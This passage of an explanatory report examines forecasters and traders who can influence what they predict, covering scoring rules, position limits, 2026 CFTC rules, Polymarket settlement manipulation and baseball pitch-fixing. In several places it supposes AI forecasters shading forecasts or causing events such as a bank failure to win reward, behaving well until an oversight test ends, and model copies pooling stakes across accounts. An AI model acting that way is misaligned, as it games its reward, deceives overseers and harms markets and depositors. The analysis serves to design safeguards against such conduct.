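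Some values of b may satisfy both conditions. In the earlier example, where steering cost $1,000, b can be at most about 8,809 before steering becomes more profitable than honest research. Keeping the shading to 5 percentage points requires b to be at least 10u. If the AI would give up $1 of score for each percentage point of overstatement, u is 100, and any b from 1,000 to about 8,809 meets both conditions. At $10 per point, b would have to be at least 10,000, so no value meets both. If the AI can steer just by printing a different number, no b is safe, even when u is zero.

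The overseer may not know u, and it is hard to infer from the forecasts. For events near 50%, detecting a 5-point bias at two standard errors takes about 400 resolved questions. Even a clear bias may not come from an interest in anyone's decision. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on pairs of opposite scenarios and found that every one skewed its probabilities according to whether the outcome was good or bad. Fourteen were too optimistic, and Anthropic's frontier models were too pessimistic.

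The overseer could change b and compare the forecasts. If b doubles, shading for an outside benefit should halve, while exaggeration meant only to raise the score should stay the same. This test might work on current models, but an AI that recognised it could behave well until it was over.

A high b also restrains only what the forecaster says. Suppose an AI wants the bank to fail and can bring it down before forecasting. It can cause the failure, truthfully forecast 100% and also get a perfect score, so raising b gives it more reason to bring the bank down.

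### Weakening the interest or the influence

Offsetting the forecaster's interest in the outcome is the best response when the overseer can measure that interest, as when a platform decides what selection is worth. A model's fondness for its developer is much harder to measure, so it may be more practical to hide what the model favors. Betley and colleagues had AI coding agents pick the best of four answers, each labelled with the name of a different model. The agents tended to favor labels from their own company, although one model had written all the answers. Telling them to load only the questions and answers, without the labels, removed the bias. A newspaper could similarly hide company names from its forecaster when the question can be answered without them. It could also use another developer's model.

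The mayor can make the decision respond less sharply to the forecast. Boutilier suggests choosing at random, with probabilities that depend on the forecast. If u is $100, b is $1,000, and the chance of renting the hall rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 30% to certainty at 50%, the forecast will be at most 5 points too high instead of 14. The drawback is that the mayor will sometimes knowingly pick the worse venue. Keeping the cutoff secret also weakens the incentive, though a forecaster who can guess roughly where it lies will still distort its forecast. The mayor can also drop the options the forecaster cares most about, if they aren't worth much to the town.

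Removing the forecast's influence works for both kinds of forecaster, so the overseer doesn't need to know which one it has. If no reader can act on the forecast before the event, the forecaster gains nothing by shading it and can't use it to steer the event. The overseer can then set b high enough to make research worthwhile. But people usually want a forecast so that they can act on it, so some designs pair forecasters against each other or reward only answers that stay sealed. An AI that can also trade, send messages or move money would still have other ways to influence the bank.

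## Limits on position size in theory and in law

When an AI agent trades on a prediction market, its stake in an event is the difference between what its contracts pay if the event happens and what they pay if it doesn't. The agent has no score to cap or clip, but an exchange can restrict its stake directly with a position limit. Exchanges imposed these limits on human traders long before AI forecasters existed.

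### Traders who can change the outcome

Companies such as Hewlett-Packard and Google have run internal prediction markets on questions like whether a project will finish on time. The employees who know most about a project can often speed it up or delay it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models what happens when these employees bet.

Each trader in the model has an opinion and some private evidence, bets for or against the project, and can pay to push its chance of success up or down. Each further push costs more than the last. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that traders push towards the side they have bet on, so optimists help the project and pessimists hinder it.

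Suppose the contract costs 20 cents, an optimist puts the chance of success at 50%, and a pessimist puts it at about 6%. If the two are equally cautious and the cost of a push grows with its square, then under the equations each trader's push is proportional to the gap between their estimate and the price. The optimist pushes up by 30 units and the pessimist pushes down by 14, so all of the pessimist's effort and nearly half of the optimist's cancel out.

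The two traders' pushes cancel completely only at a price of 50 cents. Below that the optimist pushes harder, and above it the pessimist does, so in this case steering moves the event's probability towards 50%. A lone forecaster rewarded by the Brier score would move it away from 50% if it could act before forecasting. Every bet in the market also has somebody on the other side, which gives some protection.

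### What a limit does to one trader

Ottaviani and Sørensen don't analyse position limits, but a simpler case shows what effect a limit would have. In this case, a single trader cares only about expected profit and holds contracts that will pay X dollars in total if the event happens, and nobody tries to make the event less likely.

It helps to measure the push in log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), where π is the event's chance. Log-odds are 0 at a chance of 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. If moving the log-odds by m costs km²/2 dollars, the trader maximises

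Xπ − km²/2.

A small extra push raises π by π(1 − π) times the size of the push, so the best push is

m = Xπ(1 − π)/k,

where π is the chance after the push. The table below sets k at $1,000, which means that turning a coin flip into a 73% chance costs $500.

| Payout if the event happens | Where a 50% event ends up | Where a 1% event ends up |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 56% | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 82% | 1.1% |
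| $20,000 | 88% | 1.3% |
| $22,000 | 89% | 63% |
| $85,000 | 96% | 91% |

For small positions on the coin flip, the push is proportional to the limit, and the profit from pushing is proportional to the square of the limit. A trader with $1,000 at stake gains about $31 by pushing, while a trader with $100 at stake gains about 31 cents. Both gains are above zero, so a limit can't end steering completely unless it bans the bet. But a fixed cost can. If steering takes $40 worth of time before it has any effect, the trader with $1,000 at stake will leave the event alone, because the cost exceeds the $31 gain.

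For the unlikely event, by contrast, the first part of a push gains the trader almost nothing, because π(1 − π) is only about 0.01, but each further step gains more as the probability approaches 50%. The trader therefore either barely influences the event or pushes it most of the way, switching from one to the other at a payout a little above $21,000. A limit just below that payout prevents nearly all of the steering, but very little is prevented if the limit is slightly too high. To set the limit safely, the exchange would have to know how much it costs to bring about the event.

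### Money risked and money paid out

Some markets limit how much money a trader may risk, which is not the same as limiting the trader's stake in the outcome. For years PredictIt, a political market run for research, limited each trader to $850 in any one contract. Each contract pays $1 if the event happens, so the payout from $850 depends on the price.

| Price | Contracts for $850 | Payout if the event happens | Profit |
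|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 1,700 | $1,700 | $850 |
| 10 cents | 8,500 | $8,500 | $7,650 |
| 1 cent | 85,000 | $85,000 | $84,150 |

The limit is loosest for unlikely events, which are the ones a trader can gain most by causing. In the earlier example, a trader who spent $850 at 50 cents would raise the event's chance from 50% to 60%, while one who spent $850 at 1 cent would raise it from 1% to 91% and would be willing to pay about $24,000 to do so. A trader who bet $850 that a 1% event won't happen would gain less than $9.

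Buying 85,000 contracts at 1 cent would be hard in practice. Event contracts in the US are currently fully collateralised, so a seller has to put up the other 99 cents of each contract. If the same $850 limit applies to sellers, the buyer needs about a hundred of them, all betting the maximum. The price would probably rise well before the buyer found that many.

An exchange could limit the number of contracts instead. With a limit of 1,700 contracts, no trader could collect more than $1,700 from an event, whatever the price. But this reduces the reward for research on unlikely events. Suppose a trader discovers that an event priced at 1 cent has a 2% chance of happening. Under the $850 limit, the discovery is worth $850 on average. Under the 1,700-contract limit, it is worth $17, and few people would do much research for that.

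### The Policy Analysis Market

The best-known dispute about small stakes concerned the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, was preparing in 2003. It would have let people bet on political and military developments in the Middle East. The Pentagon cancelled it after critics objected that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) calls it the emblematic example of concerns about manipulation and notes that the media caricatured it as "terrorism futures".

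Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked on the design, replied that traders would have bet only tens of dollars. The arithmetic mostly supports him, but the payout depends on the price. A winning $50 bet pays $100 at a price of 50 cents, $5,000 at 1 cent and $50,000 at a tenth of a cent. A group with a hundred accounts could win a hundred times as much if it found enough people to bet against.

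A market can also limit the total. In a design that Hanson developed, traders bet against an automated market maker that pays them according to a scoring rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a group that raises the price of an event from 1% to 100% and then causes the event earns about 4.6 times the rule's scale, or $461 if the scale is $100, however many accounts it uses. The group could earn more only by winning money from other traders.

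The calculation should also include what an attacker could earn elsewhere. A group that expected an attack to hurt airlines could already have bet far larger amounts against airline shares. Chakraborty and Das similarly note that prediction markets are essentially no different from stock and futures markets, which people have long used to make predictions.

Limiting stakes works less well against an attacker who wants to mislead. In its June 2026 proposal, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the agency that regulates American derivatives, warns that people planning an attack could bet against it to make the attack look unlikely and draw attention elsewhere. A $50 limit caps each account's loss from this deception at $50, but it also restricts honest traders who might correct the price. The overseer's dilemma applies here too, because a small stake discourages attacks for profit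 but makes the forecast cheaper to distort.

### Contracts that pay on a price

Position limits on ordinary financial contracts address a closely related problem. A cash-settled contract pays according to a published price, such as a share's closing price, without the share changing hands. A trader can buy contracts that pay more when the share closes higher, then buy the share shortly before the close to push its price up. This is price manipulation in the share market, and it is also steering, because the closing price is the event that the contract pays on.

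*Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) shows that a trader can expect to profit this way without private information about the share's value, and that the profit falls towards zero as more manipulators compete.

To illustrate the position limit with a simplified example, suppose every 1,000 shares the trader buys raise the closing price by 1 cent. The trader pays the raised price for every share and later sells at the original price.

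| Shares covered by the contracts | Best number of shares to buy | Rise in closing price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5 cents | $250 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 50 cents | $25,000 |

Cutting the limit to a tenth reduces the distortion to a tenth and the profit to a hundredth, as with the coin flip. A regulator that tolerates a 5-cent distortion would set the limit at 10,000 shares in this market. In a busier market, where the same purchase moved the price half as much, the limit could be 20,000.

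In *Position limits for cash‐settled derivative contracts*, Dutt and Harris (2005) drew on research into how trading moves prices to develop a model that regulators could use to limit the positions traders carry into final settlement. They recommend such limits for markets where surveillance isn't good enough to catch manipulation. The model's limits were largely inconsistent with those that exchanges used. An existing limit is therefore poor evidence that somebody calculated a safe position size, and a developer shouldn't simply copy one for an AI trader.

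### Two traders who decide the outcome

Chakraborty and Das study people who completely control the outcome. Alice and Bob each cast a vote of 0 or 1, and a contract pays the average of the two votes. Each has private evidence that would determine an honest vote. Before voting, Alice and then Bob can move the contract's price, which starts at 50 cents. Each earns the amount by which their own trade improves the price's score.

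Suppose the market uses the Brier score and Alice raises the price. Her best vote is then 1, whatever Bob does. Bob can join her by raising the price to $1 and voting 1, or he can oppose her by voting 0, which makes the average vote 0.5, and moving the price back to 50 cents. If Alice has raised the price to 90 cents, joining her earns him 0.01 and opposing her earns him 0.16. If she stops at 75 cents, both choices earn him 0.0625. So she stops at 75 cents, where he earns just enough to join her, and she earns 0.1875.

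The final price is then $1, and both vote 1. This market is perfectly accurate by any measure, but its price reveals very little about Alice's or Bob's evidence.

Alice trades more informatively if Bob is very likely to stay out of the market, because then he votes honestly. For example, if she thinks there is a 75% chance that his evidence favours a vote of 1, she chooses the collusive price of 75 cents unless the chance that he stays out is above about 95%.

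Voting costs nothing in the model, so smaller payments would help only if the two voters had another reason to vote honestly, such as a reputation to protect.

### Many small traders

A market's forecast is more trustworthy if no trader is large enough to move the price far. Oesterheld and colleagues show in an appendix that markets of small traders settle near fixed points, where the price is close to the event's probability after the price has influenced it.

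Suppose a position limit stops any one trader from moving the price by more than 1 cent, and the event's probability changes by at most a quarter as much as the price. If the price is 3 cents below the event's probability, a trader can buy up to the limit and still expect a profit, because the purchase raises the price by 1 cent and lowers the probability by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Traders can keep buying profitably until the gap shrinks to about 1.25 cents. A small trader gains more by treating the event's probability as fixed and betting on the gap than by distorting the price to steer the event, as a large trader might.

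This makes the forecast nearly accurate, but the outcome can still be bad. Suppose the price starts at 65 cents in the bank example, where the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The depositors' reaction makes the chance of a run 66%, so buying is slightly profitable. Each purchase raises the chance a little further, and the price climbs to about 90 cents. The bank then probably fails, although no trader broke the limit or tried to cause a run.

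The result also depends on the small traders acting separately. If one person controls a hundred accounts, or a hundred traders agree to act together, their positions count as one.

### Bans and limits in American law

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main American statute on derivatives, prohibits manipulating the price of a futures contract or a swap. The CFTC treats event contracts as swaps or futures. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) explains that its Rule 180.1 also bans schemes to defraud or manipulate, including trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source.

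In a traditional manipulation case, the government must prove that the accused could influence the price, intended to do so and caused an artificial price. Steering an event can be hard to prosecute under this test because the resulting price may not be artificial. For example, if a trader bets against a product launch and then sabotages it, a low price for the launch is correct. A prosecutor might have more success with a fraud charge, or with the ordinary laws against sabotage and bribery.

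One of the statute's definitions is more relevant to this problem. It lists, among the things that can underlie a derivative, an occurrence that is "beyond the control of the parties" to the contract and has economic consequences. Proper scoring rules depend on almost the same assumption, that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets* (2026), a request for public comment, describes the duties of exchanges. They may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and they must monitor trading to prevent it. They must also adopt position limits or position accountability for speculators where necessary and appropriate to reduce the threat of manipulation. Under position accountability, a trader may exceed a set level but must then explain the position if the exchange asks, and the exchange can order the trader not to increase it.

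The CFTC says in its general guidance that limits are unnecessary where the threat of manipulation is very low, as with contracts on major currencies. For cash-settled contracts, it tells exchanges to set final-month limits no higher than necessary to minimise the potential for manipulation. That standard includes no formula, which may help explain why Dutt and Harris found such inconsistent limits.

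A position limit is useful alongside a ban on manipulation because it is much easier to enforce. An exchange can show that a trader broke a limit by counting contracts, but to show manipulation it has to reconstruct what the trader did and why, usually after the damage has happened. JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance* reports that no exchange had disciplined a trader for alleged manipulation of an event contract until February 2026, when Kalshi announced two cases in which it alleged that the traders either knew the outcome or could control it.

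The ban and the limit also strengthen each other. The risk of punishment provides the fixed cost required in the one-trader example, and the limit can bring the profit below that cost. Suppose the authorities catch and punish one steerer in twenty. If a trader stands to make $84,150 from causing a 1-cent event, the penalty must be about $1.7 million before steering loses money on average. If the exchange limits the trader to 1,700 contracts, the profit is $1,683 and a penalty of about $34,000 is enough. Many traders could pay $34,000, so the threat is more believable.

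### Adding up positions

Traders could get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so the CFTC adds up the positions in all accounts under common ownership or control, and counts a financial interest of 10% or more as ownership. It also combines the positions of traders who act together under an express or implied agreement. A fund that pools money from many people gets the same limit as a single trader.

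Deciding which contracts to add together is harder. Like reward caps, position limits are less effective when one act affects many questions. A trader with 1,700 contracts on each of ten questions about one bank could win $17,000 from a single act.

In March 2026, the CFTC requested comment on how exchanges should aggregate limits across similar event contracts, and whether the test should be the same underlying reference or a similar one. It also asked whether event contracts need different limits from other derivatives, and what makes a contract readily susceptible to manipulation.

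Another of its questions is whether exchanges should let customers trade on margin, which means putting up only part of the money. Margin trading would weaken any limit on money risked. If a trader had to put up only a fifth of the price, $850 would buy 8,500 contracts at 50 cents instead of 1,700.

### The rules of 2026

The questions had become pressing because the number of contracts had grown quickly. According to the CFTC, American exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025. An exchange can certify that its own contract is lawful and list it with one business day's notice to the agency. The agency's staff don't have time to work out who could influence each event.

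CFTC staff sent the exchanges an advisory on March 12, 2026, the same day the agency released its questions. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) describes the advisory as supportive of prediction markets, including those on sports. But *Sports Contracts ‘Based On Actions Of Single Individual’ May Be Manipulation Risk* (O'Boyle, 2026) reports that staff also warned in the advisory that contracts "based on the actions of a single individual or small group" may be open to manipulation.

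The June proposal concerned which contracts exchanges may list. The statute lets the CFTC ban an event contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. The proposal set out the factors the agency would weigh, including a particular risk of manipulation and the chance that a contract would encourage crime. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in its memo *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) that the proposal covered only part of what the agency had asked about in March. The firm expects further rules.

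The proposal distinguishes contracts on whether a named person will commit a crime, which could give someone a reason to commit it, from contracts on the crime rate across a wide area over a long period, which generally don't because one more crime hardly changes the rate. The proposal applies similar reasoning to sports contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) lists several kinds that the CFTC would probably reject, including contracts on injuries, referees' decisions and single events such as the outcome of one pitch. The CFTC found contracts on a whole match more acceptable.

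However, under the proposal the CFTC would consider only the event that decides the payment, not its possible causes. Cleary Gottlieb gives the example of a contract on how much crude oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The CFTC would not treat it as a contract on war, even though a military attack could stop the oil. Somebody able to disrupt shipping could still profit from the contract, so the exchange would have to rely on surveillance, its general duty to avoid manipulable contracts and any position limit it had set.

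The CFTC also treats it as a reason against a ban if trading would probably move to less regulated foreign markets. The same argument applies to a strict position limit, because a trader who wants a larger stake may be able to get one on an offshore exchange that reports nothing to American regulators.

Two final rules followed at the end of the year. On November 23 the CFTC announced new reporting requirements for certain fully collateralised event contracts (reprinted in Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). The rule takes effect on January 29, 2027, and requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should make position limits easier to enforce, since an exchange can't add up one person's accounts without knowing who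 owns them.

On December 4 the CFTC approved the final version of its June proposal. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no details of the provisions. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the CFTC has also proposed adding to its rules its claim of exclusive authority over event contracts. That would make it harder for states to impose their own restrictions.

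### What insurers do differently

Insurance also pays when an event happens, and insurers have always had to worry about customers who cause the event. In its March questions, the CFTC asked how event contracts compare with insurance.

Insurance law generally requires an insurable interest, meaning that the policyholder would lose something if the event happened. People can insure their own houses but not a stranger's. The principle of indemnity then limits the payout to the size of the loss. If a house is worth $300,000 and the policy pays $300,000, the owner gains nothing from a fire. If the policy pays $500,000, a fire is worth $200,000 to the owner. (Life insurance is an exception, since it pays an agreed sum, but the buyer still needs an insurable interest when taking out the policy.)

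These rules limit the policyholder's net stake, which is the payout minus the loss. Boutilier's remedy for a forecaster with an interest in the mayor's decision is much the same: the payment cancels the interest. Similarly, futures traders who hedge can get exemptions from position limits, but a standard hedge can't exceed the business risk it offsets. A wheat farmer with a large futures position may have a smaller net stake in the price than a speculator with a modest one.

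Cancelling the stake has a drawback, because an owner with full insurance has less reason to prevent a fire. Insurers often deal with this by having the owner pay the first part of any loss, so that the owner still has a reason to prevent one.

These rules would make a prediction market much less useful for forecasting. People could bet only if they stood to lose from the event, and only enough to cover that loss, so anyone who had merely studied the question would have to stay out. Indemnity also removes the profit from being right. That suits a contract for sharing risk, but a forecaster needs some incentive to be accurate, as the flat honest-score curve showed.

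### Traders that nobody can fine

A court can fine the company that runs an AI trader, which gives the company a reason to supervise it. The AI itself has no money or freedom to lose. Unless its developers build a penalty into its reward, the threat of punishment has no direct effect on an AI that cares only about trading profits. Even with a penalty, the AI may learn to influence events in ways the developers don't detect.

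Position limits are less effective for an AI than for a person. A person who has bet $100 on a coin flip won't spend an evening pushing it for an expected gain of 31 cents, but an AI that cares only about its profit will. It may push much further if its developer pays for computing time and hired help, because these then cost the AI nothing. In the formula, this makes k very small, so even a small X leads to a large push.

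The rule on listing contracts is easier to apply to AI forecasters, because it takes effect before anyone has a reason to influence the outcome. Developers can avoid rewarding an AI for forecasts of events that it, or a few people it talks to, could decide. They can also favor questions about totals and averages, as the CFTC does with crime rates.

But the regulators' test can miss events that the forecast itself influences. No single depositor controls a bank run, so a contract on a run could pass if the only test is whether a small group decides the outcome. The newspaper's AI can still cause the run by publishing a forecast that all the depositors read. Developers therefore have to consider who will see the forecast as well as who controls the event.

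Limits on the number of contracts can also apply to AIs, since an exchange's software can refuse an order without anyone deciding what the AI intended. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one trader. Suppose a thousand customers of an investing app each let the same AI model trade for them, and each buys 1,700 contracts. Every account is within its limit, and no customer owns a share of another's account. But if the copies of the model trade to increase their combined profit, together they have a stake of $1.7 million.

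The CFTC's test of common control might cover separate accounts if one company's model makes all the trading decisions for them. Its test of an implied agreement is harder to apply to copies of a model that never communicate. To apply one position limit to all the accounts, an exchange would need to know which model placed each order, as well as whose money it was.

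## What bettors did when they could move the outcome

On February 12, 2026, Polymarket opened trading in a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute round as at the start, and nothing otherwise. Rounds ran continuously. Anyone holding the contract could also trade Bitcoin, and a large enough trade just before a round ended could turn a losing bet into a winning one. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found strong signs that some traders did this.

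Polymarket later changed the contract, which made the outcome harder to influence but didn't limit anyone's stake. American baseball, by contrast, capped bets after bettors paid a player to fix pitches.

### The last ten seconds

Polymarket took its official price from Chainlink, which combines prices from many exchanges. Dai and colleagues looked for steering on Binance, the largest of those exchanges, whose price usually stayed within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's.

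Far more money changed hands in Bitcoin than in bets on its price. In the median round, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket, each worth at most $1, while $3.15 million of Bitcoin was traded on Binance. But the median price change over a round was only 0.066%, so a small push in the last few seconds could often decide the result.

The launch served as a natural experiment because no five-minute contract had existed before it. Dai and colleagues measured the gap between what traders bought and sold on Binance in each ten-second interval. After the launch, the gap in the last ten seconds of a round, relative to the rest of the round, was about 50% larger than before. Price movements in those seconds were 15% larger.

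The extra trading was concentrated in rounds where it could change the result. In about 6% of rounds, the contract still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close. The late jump in the imbalance was about 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others.

About a tenth of the late price movement then reversed within ten seconds of the close, and about a quarter did in the near-even rounds. There was no such reversal before the launch. Traders who act on real news move the price for longer than ten seconds, so the reversal suggests that the late traders had some other reason to trade.

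Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the Bitcoin trading was innocent hedging, where a firm that has sold many contracts on a rise buys Bitcoin to protect itself. First, firms that had sold contracts built up their exposure gradually, but the Bitcoin trading came in a burst at the end. Second, many bursts came when one side was almost certain to win. A small change in Bitcoin's price barely affects the contract's value at that point, so the firm has almost nothing to hedge.

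### Overturned favorites

To see whether the bursts changed results, Dai and colleagues selected the tenth of rounds with the most lopsided late trading. In these 1,613 rounds, the imbalance in the last ten seconds was at least 16 times the typical imbalance earlier in the same round. They call these rounds manipulated, although the one-tenth cut-off is only a convention. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

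| Favorite's chance ten seconds before the close | Underdog won, ordinary rounds | Underdog won, when a late burst backed it |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

A trader who could reliably produce the result in the last row would make a lot of money, because a contract on an underdog might cost 5 cents and would pay 34 cents on average.

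These figures show that late bursts decided results, but they are weaker evidence of why people traded. Any large purchase of Bitcoin raises its price, whatever the buyer's motive, so the side that a burst backs will tend to win. The comparison with ordinary rounds doesn't separate late buying from late selling, which makes the gap look larger. And in the near-certain rounds, half of the bursts backed the favorite, which was already almost sure to win. The 1,613 rounds therefore probably include many in which nobody was trying to influence the result. The better evidence of intent is that the trading began when the contract did and clustered in the near-even rounds.

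### The 821 wallets

Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so anyone can work out what each wallet, or pseudonymous account, won and lost. Binance doesn't publish who traded, so the study can't match a wallet to a burst of Bitcoin trading. Dai and colleagues instead classed a wallet as a manipulator's if it had traded in at least five of the 1,613 rounds and made at least $2,000 in total from them.

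Of 243,155 wallets, 821 qualified. They made $8.2 million in the manipulated rounds and about $90,000 in all other rounds. Professional market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million in the manipulated rounds, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a trader could qualify through luck or unrelated information, which is a serious limitation. Selecting wallets by their profits in certain rounds will turn up big winners in those rounds even if nobody cheated, and the remaining wallets must then have lost money, because one trader's gain on the contract is another's loss. The 821 wallets roughly broke even elsewhere, but that doesn't prove they cheated, since traders who were merely lucky would also break even in the rounds that weren't used to select them. The $8.2 million is best treated as a rough estimate of what the pushes earned.

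Even so, a push could cost far less than that. In the manipulated rounds, the typical ten-second imbalance before the close was about $18,000, so a burst 16 times that size was roughly $290,000 of Bitcoin. The trader can sell the Bitcoin afterwards, and if it has lost 0.05% of its value by then, the push has cost $145 before fees. The 821 wallets together made an average of $5,096 per manipulated round.

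### Making each push less effective

A push can change the result only if the price is already close to its starting level, which is less likely in a longer round because Bitcoin has more time to move away. Dai and colleagues show this effect in a simplified model in which traders place orders one after another before the manipulator can push. Some traders know the asset's true value and the rest trade at random. If a fifth of them know the value, the model puts the chance that a push can decide the result at 48% after two orders, 20% after ten and 1% after a hundred.

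Dai and colleagues tested this on Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled under the same rule as the five-minute contract and had been trading since October 2025. After allowing for the possibility that Bitcoin trading may be unusual at quarter-hours anyway, they found that the contract raised the late imbalance by about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract. They detected no effect on the size of price movements and no reversal afterwards.

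The longer round may not be the only reason for the drop. If Bitcoin's movements from one minute to the next are independent, it typically moves only about 1.7 times as far in fifteen minutes as in five, which seems too small a difference to explain such a large drop. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute launch, when traders may not yet have thought of pushing the price. Too little money to be won doesn't explain the drop, though, because the fifteen-minute contract was the most heavily traded of its kind at the time.

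The second comparison is more direct, because Polymarket changed the rule for the five-minute contract itself. Dai and colleagues published their first version on June 30, 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price instead of the price at a single instant. Since August 14, the average has covered 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much as it did before.

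Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days after August 14.

| | Before averaging | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in late imbalance over the pre-launch pattern | 30% | 13% |
| Near-certain favorite lost, ordinary rounds | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Near-certain favorite lost, when a late burst opposed it | 27% | 2.5% |
| Suspected wallets' profit in manipulated rounds | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
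| Suspected wallets' profit in all rounds | $6.3 million | $0.4 million |

The change in late trading is better evidence than the fall from $7.4 million to $8,000, because it doesn't depend on picking out winners. Dai and colleagues chose these 921 wallets for their profits before the switch, and traders chosen that way usually do worse afterwards, even if no rule changes. Only 323 of the wallets were still trading the contract after the switch. In the late trading, the jump was about 3.3 times as large in near-even rounds as in the others before the switch, and Dai and colleagues could detect no difference after it.

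A trader could respond by pushing the price earlier, to move the whole 60-second average. Dai and colleagues found little sign of this. Some trading did shift to earlier in the minute, but the shift wasn't concentrated in the near-even rounds. An early push is also riskier, because other people have most of a minute to move the price back.

### Averaging compared with a position limit

Neither change capped the size of anyone's position. Dai and colleagues list such a cap among possible remedies in their conclusion, along with a tax on late Bitcoin trades, but they don't test the cap.

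Cutting a trader's position limit and cutting the effect of a purchase on the settlement price by the same proportion reduce the manipulator's gain equally, because the gain depends on the position multiplied by that effect. In the example of contracts on a share's closing price, a trader with contracts covering 10,000 shares did best by buying 5,000 shares, for a profit of $250. If a purchase moves the settlement price only a sixth as much, the best plan is to buy 833 shares, for a profit of about $7. Cutting the position limit to a sixth, or 1,667 shares, would lead to the same purchase and the same profit.

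Unlike a limit on each wallet, averaging the price lets honest traders bet as much as they like, so someone who has done good research can still profit fully from it. Averaging also works even if a manipulator opens many wallets, which would get around a per-wallet limit.

The Bitcoin contract pays all or nothing, so the trader has to move the settlement price by a certain distance. After the switch, a push in the last ten seconds has to move Bitcoin's price six times as far. If the price moves in proportion to the amount bought, the trader has to buy six times as much Bitcoin and loses six times as much on each dollar spent, so the total cost rises 36-fold. The $145 push would cost $5,220, slightly more than the suspected wallets had been making per manipulated round in the main sample. The $145 is only an illustration, but it shows how a moderate change in effectiveness can remove most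 of the profit.

### Baseball's $200 cap

On November 10, 2025, Major League Baseball (MLB, 2025) announced that its betting partners would accept no more than $200 on any wager about a single pitch, such as whether it would be a ball or a strike. The partners cover more than 98% of the American betting market. They also stopped including these wagers in parlays, which combine several bets into one that pays only if all of them win. MLB explained that a single player can decide the result of a pitch and that one pitch may not matter to the game, while most other bets on players depend on several events and more than one person.

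Federal prosecutors had announced charges against two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, the day before. *Two Current Major League Baseball Players Charged in Sports Betting* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, describes an alleged scheme that began in May 2023. Clase told bettors in advance how he would throw certain pitches, and they won at least $400,000. In June 2025, according to the indictment, the bettors agreed to pay Ortiz $5,000 to throw a ball instead of a strike in one game and $7,000 to do it in another, and to pay Clase the same amounts for arranging it. They won at least $60,000 on Ortiz's pitches.

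A jury in Brooklyn convicted Clase on December 7, 2026, of conspiring with gamblers and helping them win bets by deliberately throwing pitches outside the strike zone, as Salina Post's *MLB scandal* (2026) reports. The jury convicted Ortiz of conspiring to launder money but acquitted him of three other conspiracy charges. The case centered on 20 pitches, 18 of them Clase's. If those pitches account for all the winnings, the bettors made an average of about $23,000 per pitch.

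### How small bets can pay for a bribe

In most of the earlier examples, the person who steered the event also held the stake. Bribery separates the two. A pitcher who takes a fixed payment has no bet for a sportsbook to limit, and the bettors never touch the ball. (The separation wasn't complete here. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, Clase gave one of the bettors $15,000 to wager on Ortiz's second pitch.)

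If n bets each win w dollars, the bettors still profit after paying any bribe smaller than n × w. The $200 cap reduces w but does not limit n. At even odds, a $200 bet wins $200, so 70 successful bets would cover the $14,000 that the bettors allegedly agreed to pay for the second of Ortiz's pitches. Winning $23,000 would take 115 bets.

The difficulty of placing 70 bets depends on how many people are needed. TSN's *MLB sportsbooks agree to establish limit on pitch bets amid gambling scandal* names 23 companies in the agreement. Four people who each had an account with all 23 could place 92 bets without using any account twice. Several of the companies operate in only a few places, so more people would be needed in practice. The bettors were already spreading their wagers across several gambling platforms before the cap, according to the indictment described in Defector's *Emmanuel Clase and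 Luis Ortiz indicted for elaborate pitch rigging scheme*.

A larger group is easier to catch. If each member has a 1% chance of giving the scheme away, a group of four has a 4% chance of exposure and a group of 70 has about a 50% chance. Seventy bets on the same minor pitch may also look suspicious. Inquisitr's *Brooklyn jury finds Guardians' Emmanuel Clase guilty on all 4 conspiracy counts* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of other outlets' reports, says that MLB began its investigation after the sportsbook FanDuel flagged unusual betting on Ortiz's second pitch. Under the cap, though, each of the 70 bets would be small enough to look ordinary, so the sportsbooks would have to compare their records to notice the pattern.

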